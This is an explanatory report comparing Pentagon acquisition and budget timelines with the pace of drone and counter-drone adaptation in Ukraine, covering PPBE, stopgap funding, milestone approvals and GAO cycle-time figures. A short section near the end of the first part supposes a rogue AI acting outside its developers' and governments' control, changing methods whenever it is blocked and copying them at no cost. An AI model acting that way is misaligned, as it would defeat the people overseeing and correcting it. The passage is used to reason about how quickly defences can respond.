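# Military acquisition timelines and battlefield adaptation, from Pentagon budgeting to Ukraine's drone war

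## What acquisition and adaptation mean, and how their speeds are measured

Military acquisition is the process by which armed forces decide on, pay for, develop, test, buy and deliver equipment. The Pentagon's most expensive weapon programs take an average of just over 12 years to go from program start to a first usable capability, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the Government Accountability Office's yearly audit for Congress. The small drones that Ukraine and Russia use against each other, and the defences against those drones, change much faster. CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, reported an estimate by Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the American think tank CNA, that both sides develop new ones every two weeks to three months.

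Twelve years is between 50 and 300 times as long as that, but the ratio means very little because the two figures measure different things. The American figure is the time it takes to develop new and very complicated products, such as submarines and satellite networks, to the point where a first unit can use them. The Ukrainian figure is the time between changes to fairly simple products, many of which already exist and need only a different radio or new software.

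Other examples can reverse the contrast. American engineers took apart a downed Iranian Shahed-136 attack drone, rebuilt it with their own guidance and satellite link, and had the resulting LUCAS drone in service in about five months, as Göran Roos and Johan Roos recount in Defense One's *How Ukraine’s defense industry innovates at the speed of modern war*. Ukraine's Palyanitsa was developed quickly for a cruise missile, but it took a year and a half just to get from concept to prototype, according to *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology*, a study by the Washington research centre CSIS that drew on interviews with officials and manufacturers.

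### Acquisition, and who does it in the United States

In defence, "acquisition" covers more than buying. Schwartz (2014), in *Defense Acquisitions*, includes design, engineering, testing, upkeep and disposal. The glossary in the National Academies' *Empowering the Defense Acquisition Workforce to Improve Mission Outcomes Using Data Science* (2021) adds modification, so fitting a new radio to an old drone also counts. "Procurement" is a narrower term, used for the buying itself and for the part of the budget that pays for it. "Fielding" means getting working equipment to the units that will use it. A prototype that performs well on a test range has been developed but not yet fielded.

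Congress, the Secretary of Defense's office, the armed services and private contractors share the work of acquisition. Congress authorizes purchases and appropriates the money, normally through two separate acts each year (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). The Secretary's office makes policy and oversees the whole process. Its Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment is by law the Pentagon's chief acquisition officer (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Acquisition Reform*, 2025). The armed services run most of the individual programs. Under the *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, issued in November 2025 by the U.S. Department of War (the Defense Department's new second name), they are to group related programs into portfolios, each led by a portfolio acquisition executive with wider powers over money and requirements. The House Armed Services Committee's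 *Acquisition Reform Legislative Summary* lists the same change among the reforms in the defence act for fiscal 2026. Private contractors design and build most of the equipment. A program manager who wants to swap one radio for another may therefore need a contractor to make it, a superior to approve it and an appropriation that allows the purchase.

### Drones, jamming and countermeasures

An FPV (first-person view) drone is a small drone that a pilot flies by watching video from its camera in goggles or on a screen. It usually carries explosives and flies once, straight into its target. Much of the work on these drones happens close to the fighting. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes a visit to a workshop where engineers from combat units assemble and test drones before anyone adds explosives.

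An ordinary FPV drone depends on two radio links, one carrying the pilot's commands to the drone and the other carrying video back. Both are vulnerable to electronic warfare, which means jamming, faking or locating an enemy's radio and satellite signals. A jammer transmits strong noise on the drone's frequencies so that the receiver can't pick out the real signal. Other transmitters can imitate navigation satellites and cause the drone to miscalculate its position. Listening equipment can trace a transmission back to the drone or the pilot.

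A jammer near the target has an advantage over the drone's pilot because it is closer to the drone. Over open ground, a radio signal weakens roughly with the square of the distance it travels. Suppose the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 100 metres from it, beside the target vehicle. The jammer is 100 times closer, so its noise reaches the drone about 10,000 times as strong as the pilot's commands. The link is therefore weakest in the last seconds of the flight, when the pilot most needs it.

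A countermeasure is any equipment, software or tactic that cancels a particular enemy capability. For example, a jammer is a countermeasure to a drone. Moving the drone's radio to a frequency the jammer does not cover counters the jammer, and the other side can respond with a jammer that covers more frequencies.

Some countermeasures avoid radio altogether. A fibre-optic drone sends video and receives commands through a thin glass cable that unwinds from a reel on its body. Peter Lee, a professor at the University of Portsmouth, told Forces News that the cable eliminates the radio emissions that make a drone detectable and leaves nothing to jam. The cable does not carry power, so the drone still needs its batteries. Robert Tollast, a researcher at the London defence institute RUSI, called converting an off-the-shelf FPV drone in this way a cheap and effective hack, though the cable can tangle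 or break as it trails across the ground. A jammer on the target is useless against such a drone, so the defender needs a physical defence, such as nets or guns.

### Adaptation cycle and response delay

The adaptation cycle is the time between one significant change in a side's equipment or methods and the next. The response delay is the time a side takes to field an effective countermeasure after an enemy makes a change.

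A hypothetical example shows how they interact. On 1 March, an enemy starts jamming the band that a brigade's drones use. On 1 June, the brigade gets radios that can get through the jamming, so its response delay is three months. If the enemy keeps the same jammers until the following March, the radios are useful for nine months. If the enemy instead changes frequencies on 1 May, its adaptation cycle is two months, and the radios arrive a month after the jamming they were meant to defeat has ended, even though the brigade responded just as quickly.

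CEPA reported that before Ukraine's government decentralized arms purchases, delivery delays left drones out of date by the time they reached the front.

Published figures on "the cycle" in Ukraine seldom distinguish between the two measures, which partly explains why the figures vary. Colonel Rachael Hoagland, a US Army acquisition officer who spent seven months in the country, wrote in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that manufacturers revise their software and hardware designs three to four times a year, while the exchange of jamming and counter-jamming repeats within weeks. These figures are compatible because a revision is one company's change to one product, whereas the exchange involves every unit and company on both sides. Many moves in that exchange are small, such as a shift of frequency, and require no new design.

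Analysts must also judge which changes count as "significant". An analyst who logs every software update will report a shorter adaptation cycle than one who logs only changes that forced the other side to respond. Counting only those changes is harder, because it requires knowing what happened to the enemy, but it is more useful for working out how fast a defender has to adapt.

### Four clocks

A response delay is made up of different kinds of waiting, and an institution can be quick at one kind and very slow at another. This section distinguishes four kinds and illustrates each with the imagined brigade, its drone and its jammed radio.

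The money clock runs from a request for funds until an official may lawfully sign a contract. Suppose the brigade has found a commercial radio that would work, but the current budget has no money for it, so the brigade waits nine months for the next one. If the brigade already had money it was allowed to spend on radios, the money clock would be zero. In the United States, the length of this wait depends largely on planning, programming, budgeting and execution (PPBE), the Pentagon's yearly process for deciding and spending its budget. According to the Congressional Research Service, PPBE produces the department's part of the President's budget request and updates a five-year spending plan.

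Development time runs from the decision to create a product that does not yet exist until a working version passes its tests. If no radio on the market can withstand the jamming, engineers have to design one, which takes six months in this example.

The modification clock measures the time taken to change a product already in use. The brigade's technicians might find that the drones' existing radio can use a frequency band the enemy isn't jamming, write new software for the radio, and load it onto every drone within two weeks.

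The quantity clock measures the time from the first working item until enough military units have it. Three hand-built radios can prove a design, but if a brigade needs 3,000 and the factory makes 250 a month, production will take a year.

If each step of the slow route waits for the one before, the brigade has its full set of new radios after 27 months. The software change took two weeks. The drone, the jammer and the people are the same in both cases, so it would be accurate to report either that the brigade "adapts in two weeks" or that it "takes more than two years". The clocks can also run at the same time. A factory can order parts while engineers finish the design, if somebody is willing to pay for parts that may turn out to be wrong. Software has almost no quantity clock because copies cost next to nothing, although someone still has to install them.

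Development and modification can be hard to separate. Saab and the Swedish Air Force, working with Sweden's defence procurement agency, developed and evaluated an anti-drone system called Loke in 84 days. Defense One attributes the speed to using proven components for a new purpose and to explicit permission to depart from the standard process. LUCAS likewise started from a working Iranian design. Both count as new products, although their teams skipped most of the work that makes new products slow to develop.

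### What the published figures count

GAO defines cycle time as the months between program start and initial operational capability. A program usually reaches that capability when some units have the system in its minimum useful form and can operate and maintain it. Cycle time therefore covers development and the first deliveries. It excludes the time before the program formally began, which can include a long wait for money, and the later period in which most units receive the system.

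The headline figure of just over 12 years also mixes history with forecast. In the 2026 audit, 43 major programs had already reached initial operational capability, after an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 had not, and expected to take an average of 149 months, or 12.4 years. The headline figure matches this second group; the average for all 60 programs is about 137 months, or 11.4 years. The best-known number about American slowness is therefore based mostly on plans, and the auditors expect it to rise because several programs have postponed tests and other preparatory steps without moving their delivery dates.

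David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, examined about 100 major programs and parts of programs. Tate (2016), in *Acquisition Cycle Time*, found a median of roughly eight years, with no upward trend since the late 1980s. Times were growing only among the programs that spent the most on procurement. The median is lower than the twelve-year average partly because a few very slow programs raise an average but barely change a median. The two samples also come from different decades and use different start points. Tate counts from the formal decision to start full-scale development, or just before it, for most programs, and from an earlier point for some.

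Cycle-time averages omit cancelled programs, because these never reach initial operational capability, even though the need behind them remains. The US Army began trying to replace its Kiowa scout helicopter in 1985 and was still trying 31 years later, when Tate wrote. A response delay would count those years, because it runs from when a problem appears to when something that works arrives, however many programs fail in between. It is a better measure of what a soldier experiences, but it is much harder to compile, since someone has to decide when the problem appeared.

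Ukrainian manufacturers told CSIS that concept and prototype work on a new product now takes between a few weeks and six months. Filling an order takes another three months to a year after the contract is signed. Ukraine therefore needs months to produce equipment in quantity, even though modifications take weeks. Fielding a weapon first also does not guarantee a lead in production. According to the Modern War Institute article, Ukrainians told Hoagland that they had fielded fibre-optic drones before Russia did, but that Russia then outproduced them.

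A fair comparison between the two countries measures the same interval for the same kind of product. Roos and Roos, who admire the Ukrainian model, limit it to modular products that makers can revise within weeks, such as drones, electronic countermeasures and software. They exclude submarines and next-generation fighters. Some of the 12 years is time that building any submarine requires, and reforming paperwork will not remove it. It remains an open question how much of the 12-year delay also affects radios.

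### Why the comparison bears on AI

A rogue AI is an AI system acting against the wishes of its developers and of governments, outside their control. If one ever did serious harm, it could change its methods whenever people blocked one, and they would have to change their defences in response. This would be a problem for institutions as much as for engineers, because someone would have to notice the new method, someone with authority and money would have to order a response, and thousands of separate organizations might then have to put it in place. The war in Ukraine offers evidence of how quickly human institutions can do this.

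The analogy to AI is weakest on production, because the evidence comes from a contest in which both sides need factories, parts and trained people. An AI that attacks through software can spread a new method by copying it, so the time it needs to field that method in quantity is close to zero. Defenders have to install the fix on every exposed machine, and if the countermeasure is physical, they still have to wait for a factory to make it.

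## The Pentagon budget cycle and the wait for money

In the United States, a new military program typically waits about two years between the planning guidance that begins the budget cycle and the act of Congress that first funds the program. Most of that wait comes from PPBE, the Pentagon's yearly budget process, and from the normal congressional calendar. Late budgets add several more months.

### Where PPBE came from

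When Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense in 1961, the Army, Navy and Air Force each drew up a budget largely on their own. These budgets covered one year and grouped money by type, such as pay or construction. McNamara couldn't easily see what the country spent on nuclear deterrence, because the missile submarines were in the Navy's budget and the bombers in the Air Force's. He also couldn't see what a newly approved weapon would cost in its fifth year. He and his comptroller, the economist Charles Hitch, introduced the Planning, Programming, and Budgeting System, which grouped spending by military purpose and projected it several years ahead. The Pentagon added "Execution" to the system's name in 2003.

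In the defence act for fiscal 2022, Congress created a commission to examine the process. The Commission on PPBE Reform's *Final Report* (2024) credits PPBE with making leaders consider costs over several years and letting many parts of the department give their views. It also makes much the same complaint as McNamara did, that budgets reach Congress sorted by type of appropriation and by service, which makes them hard to match to the defence strategy.

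### The four phases

Planning starts from standing strategy documents, chiefly the National Defense Strategy. The Under Secretary for Policy leads this work, which produces the Defense Planning Guidance. The guidance sets the armed services' priorities and limits, and is due in February, 20 months before the fiscal year it shapes begins. The commission found that such guidance was often late and written to satisfy everyone, and that it sometimes failed to give the services direction.

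In the programming phase, each service turns the guidance into a five-year plan for people, equipment and money, called a program objective memorandum. Services usually submit these plans in the summer. Analysts in the Secretary's Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation office look for gaps and overlaps, and the Deputy Secretary settles the larger disputes in the autumn.

Budgeting works out the first of those five years in detail and overlaps with the program review. The Pentagon's comptroller checks that prices are realistic, that programs can spend their money in time, and that each item falls under the right kind of appropriation. The White House's Office of Management and Budget also takes part, and the result becomes the Pentagon's share of the President's budget, which by law must reach Congress by the first Monday in February.

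Congress then has about eight months before the fiscal year starts on 1 October. Its armed services committees write the policy act, and its appropriations committees write the act that supplies the money. Either group can cut a program or add one the Pentagon did not request.

Execution is the stage when the money is spent. The Office of Management and Budget releases the money to the department, which divides it among the services and their programs. Only then can a contracting officer sign an obligation, a commitment that binds the government to pay. An official who commits money that Congress has not provided violates the Antideficiency Act and can face criminal penalties.

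The Pentagon always works on several budgets at once. In March 2024 it was spending fiscal 2024 money, presenting its fiscal 2025 request to Congress and building its fiscal 2026 program. Anyone with a new idea that month was competing for fiscal 2026 money, two budgets after the one being spent.

### One radio on the calendar

Suppose that in January 2024 a brigade asks for a jam-resistant drone radio that no existing program covers. Suppose also, generously, that its service agrees at once and the radio passes every review, including the one by the administration that took office in January 2025. The congressional dates below come from the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026), and the other dates follow the usual PPBE calendar.

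| Date | The fiscal 2026 budget | The brigade's radio |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Services are preparing their programs | The brigade makes its request |
| February 2024 | The Pentagon issues its planning guidance | The guidance leaves room for better drone radios |
| Summer and autumn 2024 | Services submit five-year programs and the Secretary's office reviews them | The radio gets its own budget line |
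| 3 February 2025 | The legal deadline for the President's budget passes | Congress has not yet seen the request |
| 2 May to 26 June 2025 | The administration releases the budget in stages | Congress can examine the request |
| 1 October 2025 | The fiscal year begins with a shutdown | There is no new money |
| 12 November 2025 | A stopgap law reopens the government | The radio is a new program, so the stopgap bars it |
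| 3 February 2026 | The President signs the full-year act | The radio has legal funding |

The brigade waits 25 months, plus the time it takes for the money to reach the program office. If the enemy changes its jamming every two months, it will have done so about twelve times since the brigade described the problem.

Congress's delay added only the last four of those months. If the appropriations act had taken effect on time, on 1 October 2025, the brigade would still have waited 21 months.

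The wait also depends on when in the cycle a unit makes its request. A brigade that made the same request in September 2024, after its service had submitted its program, would normally have had to wait for the fiscal 2027 budget. By early December 2026 it would have waited 27 months, and no full-year appropriations act was close to passing.

The late request also disrupted work in Congress. The House Appropriations Committee approved its fiscal 2026 defence bill on 12 June 2025, two weeks before the administration finished releasing the request. The bill's funding tables therefore had no column showing the Pentagon's request.

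Money already voted for radios would spare the brigade this wait, so much depends on how broadly Congress has defined what it has funded.

### Limits on money already voted

Congress funds defence through separate accounts, each with its own purpose and time limit. GAO's *Defense Budget* (2026) describes three that matter for equipment. Operation and maintenance money, which covers daily operations, training and upkeep, typically lasts one year, research and development money two, and procurement money three. The fiscal 2026 act provided $294.4 billion for operation and maintenance, $145.9 billion for research and development, and $167.5 billion for procurement. Once an account expires, officials can still use it to pay bills on contracts they have already signed, but not to sign new ones.

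The accounts suit a truck better than a drone radio. Engineers design a truck, then a factory builds it and mechanics maintain it. A radio that has to keep up with enemy jamming may need all three kinds of work in the same week. The military generally has to use research money to add a new way to avoid jamming, but fixing a fault in the old code may count as maintenance. Somebody has to decide which it is before work starts, and the work is delayed if only the wrong account has money left.

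Congress has loosened this rule for some software. Since fiscal 2021, it has let programs in a pilot scheme pay for development, purchase and upkeep from a single research budget line.

The commission found that because operating money usually expires after a year, offices can rush to spend it in the final weeks on less important things. That money might have paid for an unexpected need a month later.

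Congress also divides each account into budget lines, listed in tables that accompany the act. A line for "small drone radios" would let a program manager switch suppliers when the jamming changes, while a line for one named radio would not. For a fast-changing product, the breadth of a line can therefore matter more than the amount of money in it.

Reprogramming means moving money from one use to another within an account. The Pentagon can make small moves itself and report them later. In recent years the limit has usually been between $10 million and $20 million for a budget line, or 20 percent of a research or procurement line if that is less. A $20 million radio line could grow by $4 million without prior approval. Larger moves need prior approval from the armed services and appropriations committees in both the House and the Senate. Transfers between accounts also need legal authority,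 and Congress caps the amount each year.

Stricter rules apply to starting a new program, whatever its price. Even a modification to existing equipment can count as a new start if no earlier budget justified it. According to the Department of Defense's *Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution Reform Implementation Report* (2025), the Pentagon asked to begin 61 new programs through reprogramming between fiscal 2020 and 2023, and all four committees approved 43 in full.

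That is a success rate of about 70 percent, so the committees don't routinely block urgent programs. But 61 requests in four years is only about 15 a year for the entire department, and the figure excludes ideas that officials never proposed because they expected a refusal or couldn't find another program to take the money from. Replicator, the Pentagon's drone initiative, got through this system with attention from the department's top leaders.

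### What a stopgap holds up

When Congress has not passed a full-year appropriations act by 1 October, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which keeps Pentagon spending at roughly the previous year's rate. Under the resolution, the Pentagon generally can't start new programs, produce new items or raise production rates unless Congress writes in an exception, known as an anomaly.

GAO reported in early 2026 that the Pentagon had operated under stopgap funding in 37 of the previous 49 fiscal years. Between fiscal 2011 and 2025, these stopgaps lasted an average of about 123 days a year.

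The evidence on how much continuing resolutions harm acquisition programs is mixed, although officials often describe them as crippling. GAO surveyed 74 programs about the effects in fiscal years 2022 to 2024. Thirty-six reported effects on their schedules, such as late contracts or deliveries, while 33 reported little or no effect. The sample does not represent all programs, and GAO says the available data often don't allow a precise measure of the damage.

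Spending records show a delay that programs partly make up by the end of the year. In years with more than three months of stopgap funding, the Pentagon committed 14 percent of its new procurement money in the second quarter, compared with 25 percent in other years. By year-end it had committed 67 percent, compared with 74 percent in other years. For research money, the year-end figures were 81 percent and 84 percent.

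This average hides differences between programs. Work on a submarine already under construction can continue at last year's rate. The rules are hardest on new products and products whose output needs to rise quickly, and countermeasures usually fall into these groups. In fiscal 2022, for instance, stopgap restrictions delayed a contract for hardware to modernize the F-15 fighter's electronic warfare system, and officials expected the delay to cause a parts shortage.

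Stopgaps can also raise prices. During the fiscal 2024 stopgap, Joint Base San Antonio in Texas could not fund maintenance work estimated at $579,000. When full-year money arrived, the price had risen to $1,445,000. Stopgaps take up staff time as well. F-35 program officials estimated that their finance staff spent a fifth of their time adjusting budgets to stopgap limits.

Money from earlier years reduces the harm when new funding is late. When fiscal 2026 began with a shutdown, the Pentagon still had $382.4 billion in uncommitted, unexpired funds from earlier acts, according to the Congressional Research Service. Programs with a share of that money could continue, but this didn't help the brigade's radio, which had never received any.

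### The fiscal 2027 budget

Congress acted early on fiscal 2027 by passing another stopgap, which was signed on 2 September 2026 and runs to 11 December. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the law bars new production, increases in production rates, and any project that had no funding in fiscal 2026. The exceptions include cost increases on 20 shipbuilding programs and up to $2.85 billion for national security systems.

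More than 150 new military programs faced delays as a result, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of Breaking Defense reporting. *Space Force braces for stalled progress amid lack of full funding* (Williams, 2026) reported in September that fiscal 2027 program starts were already on hold until December.

The stopgap funding is unusually far below the request. Hadley (2026), in *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*, puts the frozen budget at $838.5 billion, 44 percent below the $1.5 trillion the administration wanted. Congress was unlikely to approve the full request anyway, so the stopgap is not delaying all of the difference.

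The administration made matters worse by requesting $350 billion of the total through reconciliation, a budget process that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority. About $103 billion of that was for new technology and autonomy, including cheap autonomous systems, AI and defences against drones, according to CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*. By August the budget plans in both chambers provided only $60 billion for defence through reconciliation, and the Senate had put off its vote.

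Stopgaps don't continue reconciliation money either, because they extend only regular appropriations. The Air Force had bought its fiscal 2026 F-15EX fighters almost entirely with reconciliation funds, so it began fiscal 2027 with $115 million for the aircraft, though it had asked for $2.65 billion. Golden Dome, the planned national missile defence system, had the same problem, and its director warned in August that he had no regular budget to fall back on.

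Golden Dome, however, was still progressing in November on reconciliation money it had already committed in fiscal 2026, according to its deputy director, Marcia Holmes, in DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). A program with signed contracts can keep working through a funding gap for some time, but one still waiting for its first contract has no committed money to use.

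Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee later proposed a partial fix. According to their summary, *Defense, 2027*, the fiscal 2027 defence bill would move nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into regular funding, and its priorities include drones and counter-drone technology. At the end of November, Congress had still not finished any full-year budget. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the committee, expected another stopgap until February or March. On 3 December, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a first procedural step towards a package that could combine a stopgap with the defence policy act, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026).

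### What the reform commission wanted and what it got

The commission worked for two years, drew on more than 400 interviews and made 28 recommendations. Lack of agility was one of the most consistent complaints it heard from Congress, industry and the Pentagon. One official said the process made it hard to upgrade an existing design or counter a new threat.

The commission's largest proposal was to replace PPBE with a Defense Resourcing System of three parts: strategy, resource allocation and execution. The strategy part would use analysis to set priorities at the start, and shorter guidance would replace the long document that offices now circulate for comment. The commission also proposed changing the spending rules to make some funds last longer, broaden budget lines and accounts, and allow more freedom to move money during the year.

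It also proposed a narrow change to stopgaps that would let a new program or a production increase go ahead during one if it was in the President's budget and the relevant House and Senate committees had approved it. In the example above, the brigade could have had its radio money in November 2025, almost three months earlier, if the committees had approved the radio by then.

The Pentagon published its implementation plan on 16 January 2025, four days before a new administration took office. The plan lists 26 initiatives for completion by 2028. Some are internal, such as better training and shared data systems. Others would raise reprogramming limits, merge budget lines and ease the rules on stopgap funding, and many of these need new laws. The plan does not propose replacing PPBE.

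Congress raised the reprogramming limits for all four main types of account in fiscal 2024. The full-year act for fiscal 2025 changed the limits on new starts and gave the Pentagon some extra flexibility, according to GAO.

The larger obstacles remained in late 2026. The fiscal 2026 act kept separate accounts for operations, research and procurement, and GAO still described operating money as typically lasting one year. The stopgaps for fiscal 2026 and 2027 both barred new starts. In its November 2025 acquisition overhaul, the Pentagon promised portfolio executives more power over money, but it can't give them powers that Congress has kept for itself.

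Reconciliation has so far given the Pentagon more flexibility than the commission has. The July 2025 law provided $152.3 billion that the Pentagon can commit until the end of fiscal 2029. Research and procurement money normally expires much sooner, so the longer window lets officials delay a choice until they know more about the threat. But the law provided this money only once and did not change the rules for ordinary budgets. The F-15EX shows the risk to a program that relies on it.

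### The case for going slowly

Under the Constitution, no money leaves the Treasury without an appropriation made by law. Detailed budget lines make that power effective, because a vote to fund radios means little if officials can spend the money on something else. The committees have reason to be wary, because in March 2019 the Pentagon moved $1 billion towards President Trump's border wall without their prior approval and over the objections of House chairmen.

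CSIS sees a similar danger in the fiscal 2027 reconciliation request. About 70 percent of it would go to defence-wide accounts that the Secretary's office manages, and the public documents contain little detail about what the money would buy. This would give the office considerable flexibility and make it harder for Congress to check how it spends the money.

Fixed purposes and separate approvals also help prevent fraud and waste. If Congress has paid for 3,000 radios, an auditor can look for them. A general fund for "innovation" is harder to audit, especially in a department whose own reform plan still lists auditable financial statements as a goal.

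The third argument for a common process is that nobody can make trade-offs sensibly by looking at one program at a time. Money for the brigade's radio has to come from somewhere, and the brigade can't judge whether the Navy needs it more. A common process lets senior leaders compare the two. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reported a larger choice of this kind. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect cheap drones if Congress refused the reconciliation money. *With reconciliation uncertain, Pentagon eyeing plan to retool FY27 priorities with Congress* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reported the comptroller's statement that some efforts might have to move into fiscal 2028.

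Reformers accept most of this. The commission wanted to preserve congressional oversight and proposed giving Congress better and faster data in exchange for fewer prior approvals. Its members would add that the current rules also cause waste, through year-end spending and delayed contracts.

The argument from trade-offs is much stronger for a submarine than for a radio, because a submarine commits the country to decades of spending and so justifies two years of comparison. Many new programs are small. In 2024 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin sent Congress a list of what a proposed six-month stopgap funding bill would block, and Defense Daily reported that the list contained 168 new programs worth $4.3 billion in total. They averaged about $26 million each and together made up roughly half of one percent of the defence budget.

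Concern about oversight is an even weaker reason to reject the commission's stopgap proposal. The proposal would apply only to programs that the President had requested and committees in both chambers had approved, so Congress would mainly lose some bargaining power over the final bill. The stopgap that President Trump signed in September 2026 did not include the proposal.

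## From requirement to fielded weapon

After a program is funded, the Pentagon still has to turn a written requirement into equipment that a unit can use. For major programs, this is the longest part of acquisition. A program is major if the Secretary of Defense designates it as one, or if the Pentagon expects to spend, in 2024 prices, more than $1 billion on research and development or more than $4.5 billion on procurement.

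### Who approves what

A requirement states what a new system must do, such as how far a missile must fly. Under the traditional process, a major program needs six decisions between the requirement and first use.

| Decision | Who makes it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Validation of the requirement | Until 2025, the Joint Requirements Oversight Council | The service compares ways of meeting the requirement |
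| Milestone A | The milestone decision authority | Contractors develop the riskiest technologies and build early prototypes |
| Milestone B | The milestone decision authority | The program formally starts and detailed engineering begins |
| Milestone C | The milestone decision authority | A factory builds a small first batch, and troops test it in realistic conditions |
| Full-rate production | The milestone decision authority, after the Pentagon's test office reports to Congress | The factory raises its output |
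| Initial operational capability | The service that will use the system | The first units can operate and maintain it |

The last two decisions can come in either order. The milestone decision authority is the official who decides whether a program may continue. For most major programs, this is the acquisition chief of the service running the program. For some of the largest, it is the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment.

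Milestone B has the most influence on what follows because it is when the Pentagon sets the program's cost, schedule and performance targets. Engineers have not yet finished the design, so the targets rest partly on guesses.

### Where programs lose time

Some programs build the wrong thing. Since 2018 the Army has tried three times to develop the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, an augmented-reality headset for close combat. Contractors produced nearly 10,000 headsets in the first two versions, but these fell short of what soldiers needed and are going into storage, according to GAO's June report to a House subcommittee, *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026).

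Other programs rely on technology that isn't ready. The Army is developing a short-range missile to replace the Stinger, and its program office found some critical technologies less mature than the contractors, Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, had reported. Program officials thought the companies might have used a looser definition of maturity, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines*.

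A common mistake during engineering is to start building too early. The Navy committed more than $3.4 billion to six Constellation-class frigates before it had finished their basic and functional design. In November 2025 it cut the planned class from 20 ships to two, and by the following spring it was reviewing those two as well.

Testing comes late and gets cut back. The Air Force approved production of its T-7 training jet in April 2026, but most developmental testing will not finish until April 2028. If the tests reveal a fault, the service may have to repair aircraft it has already bought. The Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile program cut its planned flight tests from seven to five and still has almost no slack in its schedule.

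Production also causes delays. The Army's second battery of Dark Eagle hypersonic missiles will arrive at least six months late because the instructions for building the missiles were missing, inconsistent or unclear. Delays can continue even after equipment is finished. Contractors completed a missile-warning satellite in January 2026, but the launch schedule was so crowded that the Space Force could not launch it before October.

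### How much of the wait is approval

The best-known figure for approval time is 800 days. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development* traces it to a paper by William Greenwalt, a former Pentagon official, and Dan Patt of the Hudson Institute. They wrote that a requirement could spend more than 800 days in the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), the process through which the Joint Requirements Oversight Council reviewed requirements. Both men are critics of the process, and their figure describes how long approval could take, so the average may be much shorter. Congressional officials also used the figure and hoped to cut the time to about five months, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform*.

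This review mostly came before a program formally started, so GAO's twelve-year average leaves it out. Suppose a program spent 26 months (about 800 days) on its requirement and then 12 years reaching initial operational capability. Cutting the review to five months would save 21 months out of 170, or about an eighth. For a radio that went through the same 26-month review but needed only six months of engineering, the same cut would shorten the wait by about two-thirds. Approval time therefore matters much more for simple products, although a purchase that small would usually have stayed within its own service's review.

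After program start, time spent on approvals is harder to separate from time spent on engineering, because staff write documents for the next milestone while engineers continue to work. A slow review delays the program only when somebody has to stop and wait for it. The delays described above came mainly from unfinished designs, immature technology, missing parts and poor manufacturing instructions.

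Milestone reviews also often fail to stop weak programs. GAO found that programs pass early reviews with incomplete knowledge and optimistic assumptions. The Space Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on a new ground control system for GPS satellites before ending the program in April 2026.

### The 2026 assessment

GAO's July 2026 assessment covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programs: 75 major programs, 23 on the middle tier pathway, and six that had not yet formally started. The Pentagon plans to spend more than $2.4 trillion developing and buying them over the life of the programs. This total excludes classified programs and long-term upkeep.

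The average time to a first capability is now just over 12 years, up from almost 12 the year before. Only two programs officially delayed their first capability by more than a year, compared with six in the previous assessment. GAO forecasts a further rise, partly because another eight programs postponed earlier steps, such as operational tests or production reviews, without delaying the final date by as much. In effect, they now plan to do the remaining work in less time.

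The Navy has moved the date for the Columbia-class submarine's first operational capability by six months, but it estimates that the first submarine will arrive at least 18 months after the contract date. Other programs give little reason to expect such gaps to close. In its 2025 assessment, GAO found that 24 of the 30 major programs that had yet to deliver a first capability had delayed it since their first full estimate.

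The average is also lower because it excludes programs without a delivery date. Six programs are working out new dates, most of them after long delays. If all six eventually reported 15 years, adding them to the 17 programs behind the 149-month forecast would raise it to 157 months, or about 13 years, even with no further delays to the 17.

### The middle tier pathway

Congress created the middle tier pathway in the defence act for fiscal 2016 to bypass the traditional process. A rapid prototyping effort has five years to produce a prototype that works in realistic conditions. A rapid fielding effort starts from a proven design and has five years to deliver it. Neither had to go through JCIDS, and by law neither counts as a major program, however much it costs.

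The pathway suits technology that mostly works already. The Pentagon rates a technology's maturity from 1, when scientists have observed a basic principle, to 9, when a system has worked in real operations. At level 4, components work together in a laboratory, and at level 7, a prototype has worked in the conditions where troops will use it. GAO considers a technology mature at level 7, or at level 6 for satellites, because testing in space is difficult.

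Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programs that GAO examined entered the pathway with immature technologies, some at level 3 or 4. Moving up even one level can take several years, so these programs could use up their five years before they had anything to field. Eight of the 18 are still on the pathway, and seven of those still have immature technologies.

The F-15EX fighter entered the pathway with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. The program to put new engines on the B-52 bomber began on the same pathway, later moved to the traditional one, and is now expected to take 14 years in all. The comparison makes the pathway's successes look slightly better than they are, because programs with mature technology often have an easier task. The F-15EX, for example, is a new version of a fighter that has flown since the 1970s.

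Pentagon policy leaves room for this misuse. The pathway is not meant for programs focused mainly on developing technology, but programs may use it to mature a capability before moving elsewhere. According to GAO, they also lack a good alternative for that work. In the July assessment, GAO recommended that programs start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed. Such a rule would make five-year deadlines more believable. A difficult engine or sensor would take just as long to invent, but the service could field the parts that were ready in the meantime.

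The effect of a published time limit also depends on when the Pentagon starts counting. The Army placed its XM30 infantry fighting vehicle on the pathway in 2018, but the Pentagon counts the five-year limit from 2021, when the program first committed money. The program did not identify its critical technologies until seven years after it joined the pathway.

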